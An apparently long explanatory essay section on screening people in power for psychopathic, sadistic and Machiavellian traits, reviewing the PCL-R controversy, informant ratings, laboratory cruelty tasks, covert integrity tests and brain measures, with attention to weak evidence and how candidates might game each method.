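Olver and colleagues cite a review which concludes that the PCL-R predicts violence after release about as well as tools built to assess risk. The Youth Version did similarly or somewhat better in a group of about 100 adolescents who had committed sexual offences. *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses* reports that, over nearly 12 years of follow-up on average, the total score and the two Factor 2 facets predicted non-sexual violence, violence in general and any reoffending with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.74. The interpersonal facet, which covers charm, grandiosity and lying,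 did little better than chance.

Factor 2 is usually the stronger predictor. In Glenn Walters's 2003 meta-analyses, the correlation with violence in institutions was 0.22 for Factor 2 and 0.12 for Factor 1. This is to be expected, because Factor 2 includes past delinquency and poor self-control, and people who have often been in trouble tend to get into it again. But *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* notes that studies disagree about which factor better predicts violence.

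Olver and colleagues found that Factor 1, but not Factor 2, predicted disciplinary reports for violence and other offences among 385 men in a maximum-security prison. Their analysis controlled for previous violence and childhood conduct problems, which overlap with Factor 2 and may have accounted for some of its effect.

Factor 1 is the part of the checklist that matters most for screening elites, but according to Palo Alto University, some researchers would normally leave it out of court reports because it is less reliable and predicts less. The studies of prisoners counted prison assaults and new crimes, not purges, wars or reckless decisions about technology, so Factor 1's weak record in them does not show that callous, manipulative leaders are harmless.

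### The dispute over the checklist

In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed the evidence for the common beliefs that people with high PCL scores are especially dangerous, do not respond to treatment and have no conscience. They found the evidence weak. The University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma* reports that Larsen, a philosopher of science there, thinks a reliable way to identify psychopathic personalities would be useful for preventing harm. Larsen objects to current claims because they go well beyond the data.

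The same year, DeMatteo and 12 other forensic experts, some of whom had helped develop or test the PCL-R, issued a statement opposing its use in death penalty cases. In Texas, for instance, a jury must consider whether a defendant would remain a danger. The usual alternative to execution is life in prison, so the danger is mostly to staff and other prisoners. The experts concluded that the PCL-R "cannot and should not" be used to predict serious violence in prison. They also warned that calling a defendant a psychopath may make jurors more willing to choose death. In 2021, lawyers for Quintin Jones, who was on death row in Texas, attached the statement to a petition to the US Supreme Court. A Texas court had already dismissed, without considering its merits, Jones's claim that the sentence rested on false scientific evidence.

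Olver and colleagues, including Hare, replied that the statement reviewed the evidence selectively, did not define "serious" violence, and did not specify how accurate a test would have to be. They cited a 2009 meta-analysis in which the checklist predicted institutional violence about as well as rival tools, none of which the statement criticised. Their own analysis of newer studies found close to medium-sized links between checklist scores and every kind of misconduct they examined, including serious violence. They also argued that raters in real cases sometimes agree well, especially when they are properly trained or work for the same side.

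DeMatteo and colleagues replied in *Death Is Different* (2020). Hare's side responded again in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, noting that its critics had accepted some of its points and disputed others. Much of the disagreement is about how strong the link between scores and trouble must be before a court may rely on it. Both groups accept that higher scorers cause more trouble on average, and Olver and colleagues also oppose using any single tool to make a yes-or-no prediction. A rule barring everyone above a set PCL-R score from office would therefore go further than the checklist's defenders recommend.

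The dispute remains open in 2026, and forensic psychologists still use the checklist widely. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that the diagnosis should no longer influence legal outcomes. Neither Larsen nor Hare is neutral, since Larsen describes the book as partly "criminal justice activism" and Hare receives royalties from sales of the PCL-R.

### From prisoners to people in power

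An assessor would have trouble applying several items to a minister or a chief executive. Someone who has never been to prison cannot have had parole revoked, and a good lawyer may have kept a person's misconduct from resulting in a criminal record. With fewer records to check, the assessor has to rely more on the interview, where a charming liar can more easily mislead them.

Olver and colleagues cite other researchers' suggestion that ratings from extensive files alone may be more accurate than ratings that also use an interview, because highly psychopathic people can persuade an assessor to give them a lower score. They also cite a study of men in jail in which those with moderate or high Factor 1 scores were better at hiding antisocial behaviour and lowering their results on several risk instruments. The questionnaire studies found little evidence that manipulative people are the best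 fakers, so they may be better at deceiving someone in conversation than on a form.

Interviews may still be worth doing. In a study that Palo Alto University describes, licensed clinicians used files and an interview, while trained graduate students used only files. The clinicians' scores varied more but predicted violence better. This might be due to the clinicians' greater experience rather than the interview.

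Few researchers have studied psychopathy in people with power. *Problem personalities in the workplace* reports that the media and popular books have spread claims about psychopaths in business that very little research has tested. The best-known study is by Babiak and colleagues. Babiak worked as a consultant to seven US companies and rated 203 managers and other professionals whom the companies had picked for management training. He used CVs, references, background checks, security reports and performance reviews in place of a criminal file, and spoke to the participants' bosses, peers and subordinates. He left out the items on parole and varieties of crime and scaled up the total from the other 18 to make up for them.

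Most participants scored very low. The average was 3.6, and 80% scored 3 or less. But eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more, and the highest score was 34. The nine people who scored 25 or more included two vice-presidents and two directors. When Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to the Screening Version's scale, 5.9% of the group reached a common threshold for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of a community sample.

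Colleagues tended to rate high scorers as better communicators (a correlation of 0.33) and better strategic thinkers (0.30), but as much worse team players (−0.71). Their bosses also gave them poorer performance reviews (−0.41). Scores had no significant relation to rank or to whether the company saw someone as a future leader. Psychopathic traits therefore did not clearly help people in this group rise, though poor reviews did not always keep high scorers from advancing.

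These results are weaker evidence about elites than their fame suggests. Only eight people scored above the threshold, so the true share among similar managers could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The companies had chosen the participants for their potential, so the sample of executives was not random, and only 21 participants headed a company or a division. Babiak did all the scoring, although Hare reviewed some of it. The ratings on different items agreed very closely, which could be because the traits occur together or because a strong general impression of each person influenced every rating. Babiak had also interviewed many of the participants' colleagues, so some of the same opinions may have influenced both the PCL-R scores and the team-player ratings.

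The study did not test how the checklist would work in an open screening programme. Babiak had agreed with the companies that nobody there would learn exactly what the research was about, so participants had no reason to prepare for a psychopathy assessment. A candidate for high office would know what was at stake and could hire a coach.

The eight high scorers also differed from the people whom advocates of screening fear most. On the shortened checklist, a final score of 30 required 27 of the 36 available points, and Factor 1 supplied at most 16. Each of the eight therefore had at least 11 points for things like impulsiveness, irresponsibility and early behaviour problems. A callous and manipulative executive with none of those traits could have had a final score of at most 18.

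## Reports from people who know the person

An informant report systematically collects ratings of someone's character from people who know that person. Babiak relied partly on similar opinions from bosses, peers and subordinates when he rated 203 managers. Informants usually have less reason than the candidate to hide the candidate's faults, and they may have seen how the candidate behaves when nothing is at stake. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a meta-analysis of Dark Triad research, recommends using several informants because most findings come from self-reports. Althaus and Baumann think informant reports may be harder to manipulate than self-reports, but doubt they would completely solve the problem.

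### How organisations gather the ratings

The simplest method is to rewrite a self-report questionnaire in the third person, so that "I flatter useful people" becomes "This person flatters useful people". Each informant answers separately, and the scorer averages their answers. An assessor can also interview informants, which takes longer but lets the assessor ask exactly what happened and who else saw it.

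In a 360-degree review, an organisation collects ratings of an employee from people such as their boss, peers and subordinates. Many companies already use these reviews for coaching and appraisal. A screening version would need questions about callousness and deceit, and would benefit from informants outside the current job. Former partners and colleagues have seen how someone treats people who are no longer useful to them, although some will hold a grudge. Investigators for top-secret clearances already interview former spouses and neighbours.

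The B-Scan 360 measures psychopathic traits at work using reports from people who know the person. It doesn't require an interview or a criminal file. Its developers had large samples of people rate their supervisors online, and arrived at 20 items in four groups that match the four facets of the PCL-R. In 2013 they wrote that the B-Scan 360 needed more research before organisations could use it. *B-Scan 360 Long Form* (Babiak and Mathieu, 2025) presents a newer version and still describes creating valid workplace measures as a challenge.

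The University of North Texas reports that employees whose supervisors had higher B-Scan ratings were less satisfied, more distressed, and had more conflict between work and family. Craig Neumann, who worked on the research, thinks it supports the idea that subordinates can credibly judge a manager's psychopathic traits. But unhappy employees may rate their boss more harshly, so this link does not show that the ratings are accurate. Better evidence is hard to get because, according to Babiak and colleagues, the fear of lawsuits and of violating privacy laws inhibits research in this area.

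### Why several raters are better than one

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined 263 samples with more than 44,000 people. When two informants rated the same person on an ordinary personality trait, their ratings generally correlated at between 0.30 and 0.45. A single rating therefore reveals a lot about the informant's own point of view. Averaging helps because one informant's harshness tends to offset another's leniency. If *r* is the correlation between two informants, the reliability *R* of the average of *k* informants is:

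*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With ten informants and a correlation of 0.30, this gives 3 / 3.7, or 0.81.

| Number of informants | Reliability if two informants correlate at 0.30 | Reliability if two informants correlate at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Averaging informants' ratings cannot remove an error that they all share. Suppose someone's true level of callousness is 4 on a five-point scale, and three colleagues rate it as 3.2, 4.6 and 4.2. The average is 4.0, because their individual errors cancel out. Now suppose this person has charmed all three, which lowers each rating by 1.5 points. The average falls to 2.5, and asking another 30 charmed colleagues would not bring it closer to 4.

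This would not show up in the reliability figure. Suppose the trait accounts for 30% of the variation in single ratings and individual errors account for the other 70%. Two informants' ratings then correlate at 0.30, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81 and correlates at 0.90 with the trait. If the trait instead accounts for 15% and differences in charm for another 15%, the correlation between informants and the reliability stay the same. But the average of ten now correlates at only 0.64 with the trait, and adding more informants could not raise that above 0.71. This assumes that charm is unrelated to callousness. If callous people are more charming than average, the ratings are even less accurate.

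Judges do seem to share errors. Connelly and Ones found that strangers often agreed about a person at least as much as casual acquaintances did, and suggest that strangers partly rely on the same stereotypes. For this reason, W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* recommends checking both whether judges agree and whether their judgements predict behaviour.

### Agreement between informants and the people they rate

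People's ratings of their own dark traits agree moderately well with ratings by people who know them. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies and found average correlations between the two of 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. Sadism may be the trait that matters most in a dictator, but only one study had measured it, too few to calculate an average.

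For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, agreement was higher when the informant knew the person better. In a study of 65 people rated by friends, relatives or partners, the correlation for psychopathy was 0.57. In another, where the informants were other people on Facebook, it was 0.09. However, Dutch teenagers and their parents did not agree about narcissism at all, despite their closeness (the correlation was −0.15).

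These correlations do not show that either rating is accurate. If someone denies being callous and has also fooled their friends, the two ratings will agree and both will be wrong.

Connelly and Ones compared ratings of ordinary personality traits from different kinds of informants. The table shows how well the informants' ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness matched people's own ratings of themselves. People with dark traits are low in agreeableness.

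| Informant | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Friends | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| People who live with the person | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Work colleagues | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Casual acquaintances | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Strangers | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Being close to someone seems to help people judge their traits much more than seeing them every day at work does. This is a problem for 360-degree reviews, because the people who know a candidate best are often the most loyal.

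Agreeableness is also hard to judge. Two colleagues' ratings of the same person's agreeableness correlated at only 0.29, compared with 0.27 for two strangers' ratings. Connelly and Ones suggest that an informant's rating may depend largely on how much the informant likes the person. If so, someone skilled at being liked could get high ratings without being kind.

### Whether informants predict conduct better

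Other people's ratings of someone's personality tend to predict job performance better than self-ratings do. Connelly and Ones found that one informant's rating of conscientiousness correlated with job performance at 0.29, compared with 0.20 for a self-rating. For agreeableness, the figures were 0.17 and 0.11. They left out cases in which the same supervisor had rated both personality and performance, which would have inflated the correlations for informants. Adding a self-rating to one informant's rating of conscientiousness raised the correlation only from 0.29 to 0.31.

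The informants in that analysis were mostly colleagues, so they might have done better only because they had seen the person at work. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* tested this with 291 informants who rated 97 people. Ratings from acquaintances who knew the person only outside work predicted performance better than the person's own ratings did. A screening programme could therefore use reports from friends and neighbours as well as colleagues, since a candidate may find colleagues easier to impress or intimidate.

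Informants do not always have an advantage, and they were no better than the people they described at predicting what impression those people would make on strangers. More importantly, being good at a job is very different from refusing to abuse power, since a ruthless minister may be hard-working and punctual.

### Charm, chosen referees and smears

Althaus and Baumann warn that malevolent people could charm their friends and colleagues, or bribe or manipulate them into lying. The simplest way for a candidate to influence the result is to choose the informants. In the studies that Connelly and Ones combined, ratings from "a friend" matched people's own ratings about as closely as ratings from a best friend did, probably because people asked to name any friend think of their closest ones first. A candidate with something to hide would choose even more carefully. An assessor could instead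 list everyone who has worked closely with the candidate, including people who left, and pick informants at random.

Clare Diane Harris, who favoured harder-to-game tests in the forum debate about questionnaires, was at first sceptical of reference reports and 360-degree reviews. Harris thought that someone with enough intelligence, charm and social skill could manipulate or threaten the raters. Another commenter disagreed. In their experience, people with malevolent traits often struggle to stay undiscovered and have to keep changing social circles, so a review might at least catch the discoverable ones. The commenter admitted that, almost by definition, they wouldn't know any psychopaths who had stayed undiscovered.

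Harris accepted much of this and conceded having been too harsh, but still worried that narcissistic people with devoted followers could get enough good ratings to hide a few bad ones. Suppose seven people rate someone's callousness as 1 and three rate it as 5. The average is 2.2, which looks harmless, and an assessor who sees only that number would miss that three people gave the worst possible rating.

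Those three people might be victims, or they might be rivals who agreed to ruin the candidate. The assessor can't tell which from the ratings alone. Using the median, the middle rating, would protect the candidate from a small smear campaign, but it would also make a small number of victims easy to ignore. The assessor would have to ask for specific incidents, check them against messages and other records, and find out whether the accusers had been in contact. Contact would not prove a smear, since people mistreated by the same boss may well talk to each other.

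### Why power makes the ratings less candid

Harris thought the usefulness of a 360-degree review would depend mostly on how much power the person already has. Informants are likely to hold back if they think the person can identify them and take revenge. Both are easier for a head of government or a company founder than for a junior employee. Anonymity offers little protection when only five people report directly to a founder, because a single detail about a meeting can reveal the source.

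People with power can also offer rewards, and those who dislike them may already have left. Good ratings of a powerful person may therefore come from admiration, ambition or fear. A bad rating may deserve more weight if the informant had a lot to lose by giving it.

One reason to collect ratings before someone becomes powerful, for instance when a party selects a candidate for a local council, is that informants have less to fear then. But they have never seen how the person handles great power. For someone who is already powerful, former colleagues may be the best source, provided they no longer depend on the person for money or a career. Harris was more optimistic about reviews that guarantee anonymity as far as possible and use evaluators who know that narcissistic people can divide opinion. Even then, Harris would combine the results with other, preferably more objective, evidence.

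### The people around Sam Bankman-Fried

Honest, well-placed informants can still fail to consider the right explanation. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later, a jury convicted him on seven counts, including wire fraud and money laundering.

People who knew him well described him very differently. Fortune (2024) reports that his mother wrote to the judge before his sentencing and portrayed him as selfless. At the trial, three former colleagues, including a former girlfriend, testified that he had directed them to commit crimes and falsify data. Neither side was neutral, since his mother wanted a shorter sentence and the colleagues had, by their own account, taken part in the crimes. Connelly and Ones also found that parents' ratings of agreeableness matched people's own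 ratings less well than spouses' ratings did (0.28 against 0.40), and suggest that parents may see their children too favourably.

Some colleagues had doubts years before the collapse. Falltide's *Affected Altruism*, a newsletter article, describes managers who left his trading firm in 2018 because they considered him reckless and could not get rid of him. One said there had been "no smoking gun", and another spoke of "one hundred small things". A review that included former staff might have picked up these concerns, but the concerns were mainly about carelessness and disorganisation.

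Spencer Greenberg, a podcaster who had met Bankman-Fried, later spoke to four people who knew him well. He asked them about the hypothesis that Bankman-Fried sincerely believed in effective altruism but had "deficient affective experience", Greenberg's term for having very little emotional empathy, very little guilt, or both. Greenberg says they found this somewhere between plausible and likely, but none of them seemed to have considered it before.

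This is Greenberg's inference, not a diagnosis. The four people answered after the collapse, when a dark explanation was easier to accept, and Greenberg had suggested that explanation to them. Greenberg also seriously considered that incompetence and bad luck could explain what happened without any lack of empathy or guilt. Critics of the theory replied that behavior such as lying to customers is not strong evidence of a lack of empathy or guilt in particular.

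The four people reportedly had not considered the idea, which matters for how a review is designed whether or not the idea is correct. An assessor who only asks "Do you have any concerns about this person's character?" will hear about the concerns that informants have already put into words. More specific questions could bring out other evidence, such as how the person reacted after hurting someone, or whether they told different people different stories.

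## Behavioural tests of cruelty, exploitation and dishonesty

A behavioural test gives someone a chance to be cruel or dishonest and records what they do, whereas questionnaires and informant reports depend on what people are willing to disclose. Psychologists mostly run such tests on students and online volunteers. Some police forces run them on their own officers, who do not know that the situation is staged.

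### Killing insects and blasting strangers

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether people who score high on sadism questionnaires also behave cruelly. The researchers told psychology students that the study was about personality and tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to choose between killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring painfully cold water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop each bug into the grinder and force down the cover. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

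Of the 71 students in the final sample, 19 chose to kill bugs, 19 to help kill them, 24 to clean toilets and 9 to endure the cold water. A student whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing to kill, after adjustment for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. Among students high in sadism, those who took part in the killing reported more pleasure afterwards than those who had chosen another task. But when the researchers did not adjust for gender and fear of bugs, the link between sadism and choice was no longer statistically significant. The task would also make a poor screening test, because more than half of an ordinary group of students chose to kill the bugs or help kill them.

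Buckels and colleagues deliberately offered only unpleasant tasks, because most people would have chosen a pleasant one and the choice would then have mainly reflected a wish to look good. A candidate for high office would have that motive anyway, and would presumably choose to clean toilets rather than kill bugs.

In the second study, another 71 students played a computer game in which the faster player could blast the slower one with noise. Before each round they chose a noise level from 0 to 10. The opponent was fictitious and always appeared to choose 0, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some could deliver the blast as soon as they won. Others could deliver it only if they first counted how often a letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text. The table shows how each trait correlated with the strength of the blasts that required no counting and with the number of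 times students did the counting.

| Trait | Strength of free blasts | Times worked for a blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, but the evidence is thin. Only 39 students were in the group that had to work, and the result for sadism narrowly missed statistical significance once the analysis included the other traits. In a group that small, the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be chance. Blötner and Mokros also argued in 2023 that questionnaires for sadism and psychopathy measure the same thing. The entry *The next distinction without a difference* in FORRT's database of replications lists one later study that supports them.

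### What later experiments found

The general link between sadism and aggression has held up better. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people in total. Those higher in sadism were more aggressive towards both innocent people and people who had provoked them, even after adjustment for impulsivity and other dark traits. They also enjoyed the aggression more, but only if they believed the target had suffered.

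Results for specific tasks are less consistent. *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024) combined the bug grinder with a noise task in a study of 120 people in Maastricht. Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* that participants who were more coldhearted, meaning emotionally detached from others, enjoyed grinding the bugs more but did not grind more of them. Psychopathy did not strongly predict use of the noise blasts, although it had the highest correlation with free blasts in the 2013 study. Counting only the bugs ground would therefore have missed the people who enjoyed grinding them, and asking about enjoyment relies on self-report again.

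Boredom can also affect whether people behave cruelly. In an experiment described in The Psychologist magazine, people watched either a boring or an interesting film while sitting beside three named maggots and a grinder. Most left the maggots alone, but 12 of the 13 people who ground any had watched the boring film. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that, in the same line of research, bored online volunteers were more likely to deduct money from a stranger. Pfattheicher and colleagues, in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, found that when people had several other things to do, boredom led to cruelty only among those already high in sadism. When they had no alternative, it also made people low in sadism crueller. A badly designed test could therefore flag people who were merely bored.

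Someone who kills bugs because an experimenter asks may be compliant rather than cruel, though compliance might also worry an employer. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* notes that researchers have used bug killing to measure obedience.

### The competitive reaction-time task

The noise game is a version of the competitive reaction-time task, the most common laboratory measure of aggression in adults. The original 1967 task used electric shocks. In most versions, the imaginary opponent also sends blasts, at levels the researchers set in advance. Researchers score participants who choose louder or longer blasts as more aggressive.

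People may choose loud blasts for reasons other than malice. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) lists retaliation, deterrence and competitiveness among the explanations critics have offered. Players also have no peaceful way to respond to a hostile opponent, and they face no disapproval for what they do. According to *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, the task does not directly distinguish hot-headed retaliation from unprovoked aggression. Screening for malevolence is mostly concerned with unprovoked aggression, so a version with a harmless opponent would suit it better.

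*Laboratory Aggression and Personality Traits* (Hyatt, Zeichner and Miller, 2019) combined earlier studies of several aggression tasks and found that psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and low agreeableness all predicted aggression, with small to moderate effects. Individual studies, especially small ones, can fail to detect such links. *A Biobehavioral Validation of the Taylor Aggression Paradigm in Female Adolescents*, which had 40 participants, found no relationship between behaviour in the task and the girls' own reports of aggression or psychopathic features.

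Researchers also disagree about how to turn the choices into a score. Elson and colleagues counted at least 13 methods. Some researchers used only the first round, before the opponent had done anything. Others averaged the volume over all rounds, multiplied it by the duration, or counted how often someone chose a level from 8 to 10. The method can change who looks more aggressive. Suppose one person chooses level 6 in all 25 rounds, while another chooses level 2 in 20 rounds and level 10 in the other five. The first has the higher average, 6 against 3.6, but the second scores higher on the count of very loud blasts, five against zero.

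When Elson and colleagues applied the published scoring methods to data from three experiments, the methods gave contradictory results for the same data. A researcher could therefore try several methods and report the one that gives the desired answer. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a later count of more than 150 methods, but finds that the choice among them only slightly changed how aggression related to personality. In *The competitive reaction time task* (2019), Warburton and Bushman defend the flexibility because it lets researchers test many hypotheses. That defence is reasonable for research, but an organisation that rejects candidates based on a score would have to settle on one method beforehand.

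*Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* reports two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 people, that used one standard version of the task. Scores correlated with other laboratory measures and with traits linked to aggression. Even with the standard version, the evidence was mixed on whether scores related to aggression outside the laboratory and whether they measured aggression specifically.

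### Games with money

In economic games, the harm is financial. *Antisocial Personality Disorder, Alcohol, and Aggression* describes a game in which the participant presses a button to earn money while an imaginary opponent occasionally takes some of it. The participant can press another button to take money from the opponent, but cannot keep it, as Millisecond's *Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm (PSAP)* explains. The participant may still press it in the hope of deterring further theft.

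In other games, players have to pay to harm someone. In an experiment that the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published in 2001, players could give up some of their own money to destroy a larger amount of someone else's. Most did so, which makes the game of little use for finding the few people who are dangerous. Many seemed to care about whether the other player deserved the money, so envy or a sense of fairness may explain their choices better than sadism does.

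The trust game measures exploitation. One player receives, say, $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends. If the first player sends all $10, the second has $30 and can return half of it or keep everything. Anna Gunnthorsdottir, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith reported in 2002 that people high in Machiavellianism were less likely to repay trust in a similar game. But the stakes in such games are small and the players are usually anonymous. In a screening test, a strategic person who thought an employer was watching would return the money.

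### Why a clear average effect can rank people badly

A task can produce a strong result for a group and still reveal little about any one person in it. Suppose an insult makes people raise the noise by two levels on average. People's true reactions differ only slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 levels, while mood, distraction and chance add an error with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 participants, the average increase would be unmistakable. But the reliability of individual scores is the true variance divided by the total variance:

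0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.20

If one person's true reaction is 1.5 levels and another's is 2.5, the less aggressive person would still get the higher score in about 24% of comparisons.

Differences between groups can mislead in the same way. If sadistic people scored half a standard deviation higher than others on average, a study with 200 people in each group would almost certainly detect the difference. But the AUC would be only about 0.64, meaning that if one person were picked at random from each group, the sadistic person would score lower about 36% of the time.

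For *The reliability paradox* (2018), Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner gave people seven well-known tests of attention and self-control twice, three weeks apart. Retest reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most of the tests. Experimenters favour tasks that nearly everyone reacts to in the same way, which leaves few differences between people to measure.

Evidence on the retest reliability of the cruelty tasks is scarce. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues report internal consistencies of 0.85 to 0.99 for the reaction-time task, so people's choices within one session agree closely. But someone in a bad mood would also choose consistently for an hour, and might choose differently a month later. In principle, averaging five sessions would raise the reliability in the example above from 0.20 to 0.56. These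 tasks depend on deception, however, and someone who has learned that the grinder is fake can hardly take the same test again.

Single small studies also deserve caution because many published findings fail to replicate. Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and their co-authors tried to repeat findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half replicated. The project did not focus on cruelty tasks, but it gives a rough idea of how far to trust one experiment with 71 students.

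### Tests that hide what they measure

Psychologists have long tried to make behavioural tests harder to fake by disguising their purpose. From the 1940s, Raymond Cattell developed hundreds of "objective" personality tests, in which people performed small tasks, such as judging the length of lines, without knowing which trait the tester would infer. But Paul Kline and Colin Cooper examined a published set of these tests in 1984 and found little evidence that it measured the intended traits.

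A more recent example is the Conditional Reasoning Test of Aggression, which looks like a test of logic. One question is why American cars used to wear out sooner. One answer is that carmakers knew less about building durable cars. Another is that they made cars wear out on purpose to sell more parts. Both are logically possible, but people who justify their own aggression by assuming that others are hostile should find the second more convincing.

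Lawrence James, who developed the conditional reasoning test for aggression, and his colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.44 between test scores and outcomes such as misconduct. When Christopher Berry, Paul Sackett and Victoria Tobares pooled a larger set of studies in 2010, they found a correlation of about 0.16 with misconduct at work, which is no better than many questionnaires achieve. The test also depends on people not knowing what it measures, and any test that could end a political career would soon have its questions explained online.

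### Covert integrity tests of police officers

In a covert integrity test, a police officer does not know they are being tested. Investigators might have a stranger hand the officer a "lost" wallet full of cash, or send the officer to a flat where they have planted money and hidden cameras. Because they know the amount, they can check whether the officer reports all of it. The situation has to resemble ordinary police work, because an unusually easy opportunity would arouse suspicion. A random test can involve any officer, while a targeted test follows a complaint or other evidence and gives the officer an opportunity to commit the kind of misconduct that investigators suspect.

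Random and targeted tests of police officers produce very different failure rates. New York City's police expanded their testing in the 1990s after a corruption scandal, and very few officers failed the random tests. Tim Prenzler and Carol Ronken reported in 2001 that officers in New South Wales failed more than a third of an early series of targeted tests. Investigators already suspected those officers, so the figure does not show how common corruption was in the force. A low failure rate is also ambiguous. Officers may be honest, they may recognise the tests, or they may behave honestly because they know any wallet could be a test. This deterrent effect is useful to a police force, but it does not reveal anyone's character.

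The law limits how much pressure a tester can apply. In the United States, a defendant has an entrapment defence if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because government agencies had sent the defendant enticing mailings for more than two years before he placed an illegal order. English courts similarly allow police to offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law but not to lure someone into it. Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge, so an employer may still be able to discipline someone who could not be convicted. The ethical problem is much the same in both cases, because enough pressure or temptation can make a fairly decent person fail, and the failure then reflects the temptation more than the person's character.

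### Testing a minister or executive who expects it

Investigators have caught powerful people this way. In the Abscam operation of 1978 to 1980, FBI agents and an informant posed as representatives of a wealthy Arab sheikh and offered bribes to members of Congress. Courts convicted one senator and six representatives. At least one senator, Larry Pressler, refused the money. But the operation tested for corruption rather than cruelty, and its targets did not know that such an operation was under way.

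A minister who had agreed to covert testing would be on guard. Someone strategically malevolent could treat every stranger with an offer as a possible tester, and still betray people in situations that no investigator could have staged. Surprise is also hard to arrange, because a minister's staff and bodyguards vet visitors and may have to be told about the test, and an executive's security team usually reports to the executive. Outside investigators would avoid that conflict of interest, but a security service that could stage temptations for elected politicians would have great power over them.

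A test for cruelty is harder to stage than a test for bribery because it needs a victim, perhaps an actor playing a junior employee who has made an embarrassing mistake. An executive who reprimands the employee harshly might be a sadist or might only be having a bad day. A staged complaint about one of the executive's allies might be more informative, because investigators could see whether the executive passes it on, suppresses it or retaliates against the person who complained. Even then, a single incident would be unreliable evidence, like a single round of a laboratory game, and staging dozens would be expensive and increasingly easy to notice.

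Covert tests would probably work best early in a career, when someone has less reason to expect them and fewer people to warn them. Failing a test could prompt a closer investigation, but passing would show only that the person behaved well once, when they had little power and little to gain.

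## Brain scans and bodily responses

Some tests record reactions people do not consciously choose, such as changes in pupil size or in blood flow in the brain. A callous candidate can give the kind answer on a questionnaire, or hand in a lost wallet that might be a test, but may find it harder to produce distress on demand. Althaus and Baumann suggest looking for people whose brains show signs of pleasure, or no signs of distress, when they see a person or an animal in pain. They think such measures might be particularly hard to manipulate but would probably require substantial scientific progress. Clare Diane Harris wanted researchers to study most of the measures below.

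| Measure | What it records | Expected result in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI | The size and shape of brain regions | Less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex and a smaller amygdala |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen in the brain during a task | Weaker responses to other people's fear or pain |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp, within milliseconds of an event | Smaller responses to fearful faces |
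| Pupillometry | The size of the pupils | Less widening at distressing images |
| Startle reflex | The strength of a blink after a sudden noise | Less of the usual increase while viewing unpleasant images |

Researchers have studied sadism much less. A sadist should react to suffering with pleasure instead of indifference, which makes some of these measures ambiguous. Pupils widen with excitement as well as distress, so a sadist who enjoyed a picture of an injury might show the same response as someone horrified by it.

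### Differences in brain structure

The prefrontal cortex helps with planning and self-control. *Common and distinct morphometric correlates of the Dark Triad traits* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by De Brito and colleagues, who found less grey matter in two prefrontal areas among people who scored above a clinical cutoff for psychopathy. Several of the studies they combined were of criminal offenders.

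Newer work casts some doubt on this pattern. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) compared 178 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers had a larger cortical surface and similar cortical thickness, which would suggest more grey matter rather than less. Surface area was related to Factor 1 of the checklist (callous and manipulative traits) in 103 of 360 brain regions, but to Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial traits) in only three.

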